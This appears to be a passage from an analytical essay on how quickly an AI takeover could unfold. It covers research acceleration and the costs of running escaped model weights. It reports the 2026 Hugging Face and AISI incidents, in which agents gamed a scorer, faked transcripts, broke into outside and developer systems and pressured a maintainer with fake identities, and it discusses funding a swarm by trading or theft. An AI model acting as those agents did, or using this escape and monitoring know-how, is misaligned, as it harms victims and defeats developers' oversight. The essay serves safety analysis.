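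The supply of chips would also grow over a few years. World Commerce Review cites an Epoch estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it grows by only about a tenth in four weeks, so the chip shortage matters most in fast scenarios.

### Thorstad and titotal

The philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the strong claim that AI improvement would keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than humans. He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly offered general arguments. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to hinder that acceleration.

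One of his main arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Economists have calculated that doubling chip density roughly every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

This example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so r was roughly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress would still have sped up enormously if the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip density. Rising difficulty stops the loop only if the effort needed for each improvement grows faster than the workforce. Estimates of r for AI software, however, are much closer to 1.

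Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. This is a reason not to assume that doubling software quality makes an AI twice as intelligent. But steady gains in chess rating soon leave the weaker player with almost no chance. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. Neither software quality nor chess rating measures how much a steady gain in general ability would help in a struggle over power.

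Thorstad's argument is strongest against the idea that a machine could rapidly improve itself to near-godlike intelligence. It is less reassuring about a feedback loop that stops early, because millions of copies of an AI that matched the best human hackers and strategists might still be dangerous.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, criticizes the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. One forecast used the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of that forecast, each doubling of the length took 10% less time than the previous doubling.

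As in the simple model above, infinitely many doublings on a curve like this take a finite time, 40 months if the first doubling takes four. The starting point therefore hardly matters. An AI that can do one-hour tasks would reach tasks that take a person a year of work, about 2,000 hours, after some 27 months. One that can do only one-minute tasks would get there after about 33 months. With steady four-month doublings, the weaker AI would be about two years behind instead of six months. titotal objected that the forecasters had assumed much of their conclusion when they chose the curve, and that the past data gave little reason to choose it.

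Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that a capable person can keep working on a project of any length. If AI is ever going to match that, the length of task it can complete must at some point rise more sharply, because steady doublings would never get it there. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't establish when, which is what the forecast was meant to predict.

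The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since published other models. A simple one assumes that the extra speed AI adds to coding grows exponentially. A 2x speed-up is 1x extra, so repeatedly doubling the extra gives speed-ups of 3x, 5x and 9x. Readers can see what the model assumes, but it requires an estimate of the present speed-up, and until recently nobody had a good way to measure that.

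### What researchers measured in 2026

Much of the early evidence came from asking people. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own speed. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

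Experiments may underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR had software developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, and estimated speed-ups of about 1.04x to 1.2x, according to the AI Futures Project. METR (2026) thinks the real effect is probably larger, because the people who use AI most were less likely to take part and participants tended to leave out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound and puts the true speed-up for coding at about 2x.

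METR staff then examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and spending on AI agents, and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews.

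The main published measurement of whether AI progress has sped up comes from METR, which used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. For Anthropic's models, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Based on all its evidence, METR's best estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

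Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7x when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

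METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times its earlier level. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain. It is the most important number, but readers have to take it largely on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that publishing the causes would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which may be true.

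A lasting acceleration in AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before, so a good idea from human researchers can raise the pace for a long time.

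The best-known objection to the 1.9x figure came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that Mythos came out of a much larger training run and that larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that he got a speed-up of about 1.4x after allowing for this. His reading fits Anthropic's own analysis, in which Claude Opus 4.7, released after the first Mythos model, was back close to the old trend line. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and not the main part. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and different sets of tests, and nearly every version gave about the same answer.

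Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' speed-ups than with its own past, so it may have been catching up. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, predates METR's report and argues that OpenAI's models had stayed roughly flat on real research tasks. Scores on well-defined tests could rise while research results stay flat, because the tests use problems whose answers a computer can check.

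Despite those doubts, the report changed the minds of people who had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and told others afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. A range of 1.3x to 3x leaves the size of the effect open to considerable debate, but it makes it harder to argue that AI contributes nothing to AI research.

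### Assistants or researchers

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Still, individuals could feel 12 times as fast while the company's progress only doubled. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long.

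This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's AI already produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about measuring progress by the amount of code. When other work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If a researcher spends half her day reading results and deciding what to try, instant coding can at most double her output.

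The feedback loop becomes much stronger if AI takes over those other tasks too, but so far it mostly hasn't. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But Anthropic's own automation index is rising quickly. According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the trend is probably more informative than the level.

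OpenAI's researchers also depend on agents more than they used to. A company chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The chart doesn't show how much the researchers discover with these agents.

METR ran a small test of whether AI models can discover ways to speed up AI training. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The two contributors METR interviewed, and an AI model it asked separately, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. The Decoder reports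 that the models made only small contributions.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent in this position to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. In an old orchard, the harvest may jump when the robot starts work, then fall back to near the old rate once those branches are bare. By this analogy, part of the acceleration of 2026 could be a one-time gain. Growth continues only if each new robot is taller and brings new fruit within reach faster than the pickers remove it.

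METR looked for such limits and found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it says it isn't confident in the result.

Anthropic's position changed within days of the report. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based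 this decision on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

### From twice as fast to a matter of weeks

Suppose that, at the pace of research before October 2025, it would take two years to get from the systems of late 2026 to one that could take over. To get there in four weeks, research would have to run 26 times as fast. If it would take ten years at the old pace, research would have to run 130 times as fast. METR's highest plausible figure for the speedup is about 3 times.

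In Rodriguez's account of how the gap might close, two years of progress now take one year, and could later take six months, then three months, then six weeks. Each step requires the pace to double again, and the measurements cover only the first doubling. METR says it can't rule out a much faster pace within six months, which is a reason to keep measuring but not evidence that the later doublings will happen.

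The largest change would probably come when AI can do research without any human involvement. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection rests on only a few months of data, and the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate. Even if Todd is right, the simple model starts only once that level of automation is reached. With a first doubling of four months and r = 2, another year passes before a doubling takes two weeks.

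Faster research might also do little to improve some of the abilities a takeover would need. An AI can practise programming millions of times, finding out within seconds whether each program works, and it can practise hacking on copies of real software. It can't make a million attempts at persuading a general or running a country's fuel supply and get a quick, reliable score after each one. A sudden leap is therefore easiest to imagine in the skills closest to AI research, including hacking.

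But AI might become dangerous quickly even without an intelligence explosion, because many plans fail if a single step fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step plan about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. That improvement might take a year of steady research. Anyone who tracked only whether the AI could complete the full plan would see it almost always fail for most of that year, and then rapidly improve.

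Progress that looks gradual to a developer could also look like a sudden jump to outsiders. Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than anything the public could use. If a model like that escaped, or if its developer released it after months of private use, governments would have to deal with several months of progress at once.

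## From one company's computers to the wider internet

To operate outside its developer's control, an AI would need a connection to other networks, chips to run on, a way to keep running after people discovered it, and a way for its copies to coordinate.

It could get these by copying itself to outside computers, which means moving its weights, the huge set of numbers learned in training that make up the model. Or it could stay where it is and use its developer's chips to control machines elsewhere. Each machine in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely, needs only a small program, so an AI could run a botnet across the internet while all of its reasoning took place in one company's data centre. The company could then stop the AI by turning off the chips, if it noticed what was happening and still controlled them.

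### Moving and running a large model

Ordinary malicious software often takes up only a few megabytes. It can copy itself in about a second and run on an old laptop without slowing it down. Leading AI models are far larger. Companies keep the size of their best models secret, but some open-weight models (models that anyone can download) have about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. Sending a terabyte takes more than two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and between four and five days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Developers can watch for transfers of this size or block them.

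The copy then needs a server with roughly eight of the best AI chips to hold it in memory. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour. Many agents can share one copy of the weights, so suppose each server can run 50 agents at a useful speed.

| Agents | Servers | Chips | Cost per day | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 8 | about $580 | about $17,500 |
| 1,200 | 24 | 192 | about $14,000 | about $420,000 |
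| 1 million | 20,000 | 160,000 | about $11.5 million | about $350 million |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, and they will fall as software improves. But a thousand or so agents would cost no more than a medium-sized business spends on staff. A million agents would need a very large data centre drawing roughly 240 megawatts, and anyone trying to rent that much would probably face questions from the owner.

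Hijacked home computers are a poor substitute. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about a sixtieth of the model, so about sixty laptops would have to share one copy and pass data from one to the next to produce each word or part of a word. With a delay of 30 milliseconds between machines, each pass through all sixty would take about two seconds, and a page or two of reasoning would take half an hour. Smaller models would run faster but be less capable.

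An escaped copy would also fall behind as its developer trained better models, which defenders could use. This is one reason an AI might do better to stay hidden inside the company, where it would have the chips and might be able to influence the next model.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the skills an AI would need to copy itself, including obtaining money and computers, copying out weights, and setting up a new copy that keeps running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5%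 in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

These were separate tasks in controlled settings with simplified defences. If an AI had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. That low rate is not very reassuring if the AI can keep trying, and the models behind the July 2026 incidents were more than a year newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The Hugging Face incident

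In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking ability. In each test, an agent must break into software with a known weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full capabilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

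OpenAI meant most agents to work alone and without internet access, but this separation had already failed during training. On 12 May an agent couldn't find a file, so it left a note asking for the file on a server that supplied agents with software. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. An internal team saw some of this in late May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes another missed chance on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

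The main episode began a day later. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, afterwards spent six days at OpenAI studying it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board by the end of 13 July.

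Most of these agents' tasks were impossible, though neither they nor OpenAI knew this at the start. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive or tamper with it. They targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

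OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that led back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful for the others. But agents also duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes blocked one another.

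On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 took part, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours soon joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to run code there, but another wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

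The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system that sorts security alerts with AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had removed the intruders and found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the material, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

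The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why, but the agents' scheduled runs may simply have ended.

OpenAI found out only after agents had attacked its own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert about unusual use of credentials prompted an investigation. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads that used this family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

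The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days. Nearly ten weeks passed between the first note and the alert that led OpenAI to act on the whole problem. This matters for fast-takeover scenarios because the break-in came after a long period in which staff saw pieces of the problem but not how they fitted together.

The incident also showed how a swarm could persist even if no single agent keeps running. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. But the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the episode by stopping its own machines. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident describes a model copying its weights to an outside server and running there.

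The independent investigators could check only part of this evidence. They saw about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited their work to events up to 13 July, so the only evidence for the part most like a takeover, the later success of the agents under investigation against OpenAI's own cluster, is OpenAI's account.

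### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI had a similar incident a few days later. According to its *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. They ran seven models 122 times in all, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. The agents had access to the real internet so they could download tools.

In 112 of the 122 runs, the agents stayed within the limits of the test. In the other ten, AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates overstate how often the behaviour arose independently, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort and some later agents reused what it had left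 behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI cautions that the agents hadn't escaped, since it had given them internet access on purpose, and that none of them tried to break into its own systems. It is also uncertain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But some agents went beyond their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

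These runs are better evidence about willingness than about the ability to spread. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts, a basic form of the coordination a swarm would need. None of the agents AISI described set up an independent copy of itself.

### A failed takeover or a badly run test

When the investigation began, Cotra expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately and were stealing answers. She later wrote that, compared with the cheating known to researchers six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked at a hidden answer, whereas this incident involved hundreds of agents working for days on a shared plan.

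Her forecast for the following six months is narrower than that comparison suggests. It covers only the first stage of her takeover scenario, in which agents become able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, on the company's own chips. The agents would avoid nearly all the difficulties of moving a large model, and they would start with the kind of access that the agents had on 19 July.

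Christiano draws a similar conclusion, saying in his first lecture that the past three to six months looked roughly like what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. Neither he nor Cotra has a way to measure how close a takeover is, and "more than halfway" is a strong impression. The remaining part could also be much harder than the part the agents completed.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, described the agent in milder terms. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and doing so fairly cautiously. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the person never intended, and it can do harm without any wish of its own. Schneier (2026) notes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity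 Challenges* that AISI's tests produced more of this behavior.

There is good evidence that the test conditions made things worse. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It calculates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging its own product with hindsight, but the claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

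The sceptics are probably right about why the agents acted as they did. That doesn't make the incident harmless, because an agent that is only trying to raise its score can still take over the computers that produce it. One company's mistakes can't explain the behaviour either. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* lists cases at Meta and at Anthropic, where three models broke into three organisations during testing.

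The strongest evidence against the takeover reading is that the agents paid little attention to people. The investigators found many attempts to tamper with transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, mostly small and obvious tests. In the cases they examined, however, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human reader, and they made little effort to hide their reasoning. An AI trying to take over would need to deceive its developers for a long time, keep the same aim from one run to the next, and have a reason to continue after securing its score. The July agents showed some continuity between runs, but their shared aim was to pass a test.

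People who disagree about the incident therefore mostly disagree about the next models. If developers can teach agents to stop when a task is impossible, and can keep monitors running on every test, the summer of 2026 may turn out to have been an unusually careless period. But if training mainly makes agents better at hiding what they do, investigators won't be able to rely on the same openness from agents next time.

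### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei takes the second possibility seriously. In an essay on 12 September, he described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a "fanatically devoted collective" and argued that a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as saying that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, since less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

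The internet takeover he warned of would be a persistent botnet, which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. His range of six to twelve months puts the start of the danger between March and September 2027. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do, not predicting that one will do it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most advanced AI develops. The warning came with a three-part plan for slowing down the industry. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for others. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts doubted whether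 a botnet could take over the internet.

There are good reasons for that doubt. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with different equipment and software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one product can't use it to get into most of the others. The largest botnets and worms have reached millions of machines, not billions. NotPetya, the Russian cyberattack of 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and Amodei imagines at least twenty times as much.

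But older attacks relied on a few flaws that their human authors had found in advance. In July, the agents found several unknown flaws in different companies' software within days and shared each discovery with hundreds of other agents. A more capable swarm might keep finding new flaws as defenders fixed the old ones. It might also attack something many other systems depend on, such as a widely used software project, and so do enormous damage without controlling nearly every device.

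Defenders can search for the same flaws and have the advantage of repairing their own systems openly, but they have to make the repairs everywhere. A hospital or a water company may need months to install a repair that its supplier wrote in a day, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it finds one. Better AI could therefore help attackers more in the first months and defenders more later. That would make the period Amodei describes unusually dangerous even if his forecast of a complete takeover is wrong.

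The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems showed early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control, according to The Korea Times. The report was published in February, before the July incidents, which are the strongest evidence for Amodei's view. Loss of control is also a harder outcome to reach than the one he describes. A botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and people could still be able to find and switch off the chips that ran it.

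Botnets have outlived determined efforts to remove them. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was small enough to go unnoticed on each machine, and it remained on large numbers of computers for years after security companies and governments organised against it. A swarm run by a large model would leave behind programs that were just as hard to remove, but to keep inventing new attacks it would also need servers full of AI chips, which would belong to someone.

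## Money and markets

A swarm that leaves its developer's data centre needs someone else's chips, and the simplest way to get them is to pay for them. At the prices assumed earlier, running about 1,200 agents would cost $420,000 a month, and paying 100 human helpers $10,000 a month each would cost another $1 million. Together these come to about $17 million a year, roughly the wage bill of a company with 200 employees.

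Earning money, moving prices and controlling companies are different achievements, but takeover stories tend to skip from this kind of fundraising to dominating markets or owning the economy. Traders can get rich without moving any price much, or crash a market through clumsy trading and lose everything. In neither case do they gain the power to decide what a chip factory makes.

An AI operating outside its developer's computers would probably need to earn or steal some money during the covert phase. One that stays hidden inside the company might not need any, because the company already pays for the chips. A takeover doesn't require moving market prices, though a crash might distract officials. The most useful companies to control would be those that make chips, electricity and drones, but owning them isn't enough, because ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. A government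 that discovers a hostile AI behind a shareholder can seize the shares. In the open phase, the ability to operate the machines matters more than legal ownership.

### Earning a fortune quickly

The least conspicuous way to raise money is to work for it, as Prometheus does at first in Tegmark's story. At the same prices, each agent costs about 48 cents an hour to run, so one that earned $5 an hour would pay for itself and nine others. But customers could buy the same work from the AI's developer, which can advertise openly and may have a newer model. Paid work could plausibly support a few thousand agents, but probably not a million.

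Trading looks faster because the profits compound. To turn $1 million into $1 billion in 30 trading days, or six weeks, the AI has to gain about 26% every day. It would earn about $260,000 on the first day and $206 million on the last.

The Medallion fund, often described as the most successful in history, made about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. That is about 0.2% per trading day, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes more than 13 years. Medallion's managers also limit its size and pay out the profits, because their methods earn less on larger sums.

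They earn less because of market impact, the change in price that a trader causes by trading. Someone who wants more shares than anyone is offering at the current price has to pay the next seller more. In many markets the effect roughly follows a square-root rule:

price move ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price change. If it is 2%, buying a tenth of a day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. The table applies the rule to a share with $1 billion in daily trading. It assumes the price climbs along the same curve while the buyer fills the order, so the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final move.

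| Order | Share of a day's volume | Price move | Extra cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.06% | about $420 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.2% | about $13,000 |
| $100 million | 10% | 0.6% | about $420,000 |
| $1 billion | 100% | 2% | about $13 million |

An order 1,000 times as large costs about 32,000 times as much to carry out. Suppose the AI knows that this share is about to rise by 0.5%. Its most profitable order is about $63 million, because any further buying would push the price above what the share is worth. That order would make about $100,000, before the cost of selling. To earn $206 million on the thirtieth day, the AI would need some 2,000 such opportunities that day. Speed would help it reach them before other traders, but wouldn't make any of them bigger. The markets for currencies and government bonds can absorb much larger orders, but there the AI would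 be competing with many of the world's best-equipped traders.

Stolen information would give the AI a larger advantage. If it had read a company's unpublished results and knew the share price would jump by 5%, it would earn about $4.6 million by buying a tenth of a day's trading volume. Criminals have done this on a smaller scale and been prosecuted for it. From 2010 to 2015, hackers stole press releases from newswires before publication, and traders used them to make more than $100 million, according to US authorities.

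### What AI systems have done with real money

In October 2025 the research firm nof1.ai gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human intervention, in a contest called Alpha Arena. DeepSeek's model gained more than 35% in the opening days, according to Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025). When the season ended on 3 November, just over two weeks after it began, that gain had shrunk to 5%. Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money, and the six models' combined $60,000 had fallen to about $42,300.

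ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that a second round had $320,000 at stake and added US shares. After two weeks, Grok 4.20 had gained 12% on average and made money in all four of the round's competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). Even if it could repeat that every fortnight with any amount of money, a thousandfold gain would take more than two years. Two weeks is also too short to tell skill from luck. Newer models may trade better, but a contest with stakes this small can't show how they would cope when their own orders moved prices.

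Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and Claude managed the stock and set the prices. Claude lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and was persuaded by staff to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, as Anthropic admitted when it announced a second attempt.

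The second attempt used a newer model and added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The shop made money, but the CEO's performance was mixed.

An AI capable of a takeover would be far better than any of these systems, so their losses are weak evidence about how much it could earn. The losses do show that a system can be good at coding and mathematics and still trade badly or agree to discounts it should refuse.

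### Theft

Theft can be faster than compounding profits. On 29 October 2026, hackers began taking $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and most of it was gone in about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). The initial investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, which gave the hackers access to a system that could submit withdrawals. Analysts blamed a North Korean group, and the FBI later confirmed North Korea's role, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

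Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, cites the theft as a reason to think that money "would not be hard" for an AI to obtain. But a thief also has to keep the money and launder it. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, froze much of what was stolen, and the total frozen soon reached $2.7–3 billion. The thieves still had to launder the rest. North Korean groups typically take about 45 days to launder money after a major theft, which is longer than the whole of Gwern's scenario. The 45-day figure comes from research by the analytics firm Chainalysis, described in NDTV Profit's *North Korea Sets Record With $2 Billion Crypto Theft In 2025*.

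The North Korean thieves also have a state behind them and an established network of launderers, while an AI would have to find its own launderers. But it could manage with far less money, since 1% of the roughly $3.3 billion the thieves kept would pay for the 1,200 agents and 100 helpers for nearly two years. Morgan S therefore seems right about modest sums. It is much less clear that anyone could spend billions within weeks without attracting attention.

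### Moving prices

The Binance theft did move prices, but not by much. Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, fell by a little over 3% before the market steadied.

Machines caused a far more violent move on 6 May 2010, known as the flash crash. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, later reconstructed it in a joint report. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and passed them back and forth to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. Other firms' systems paused or withdrew, leaving few buyers.

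The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by three o'clock, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

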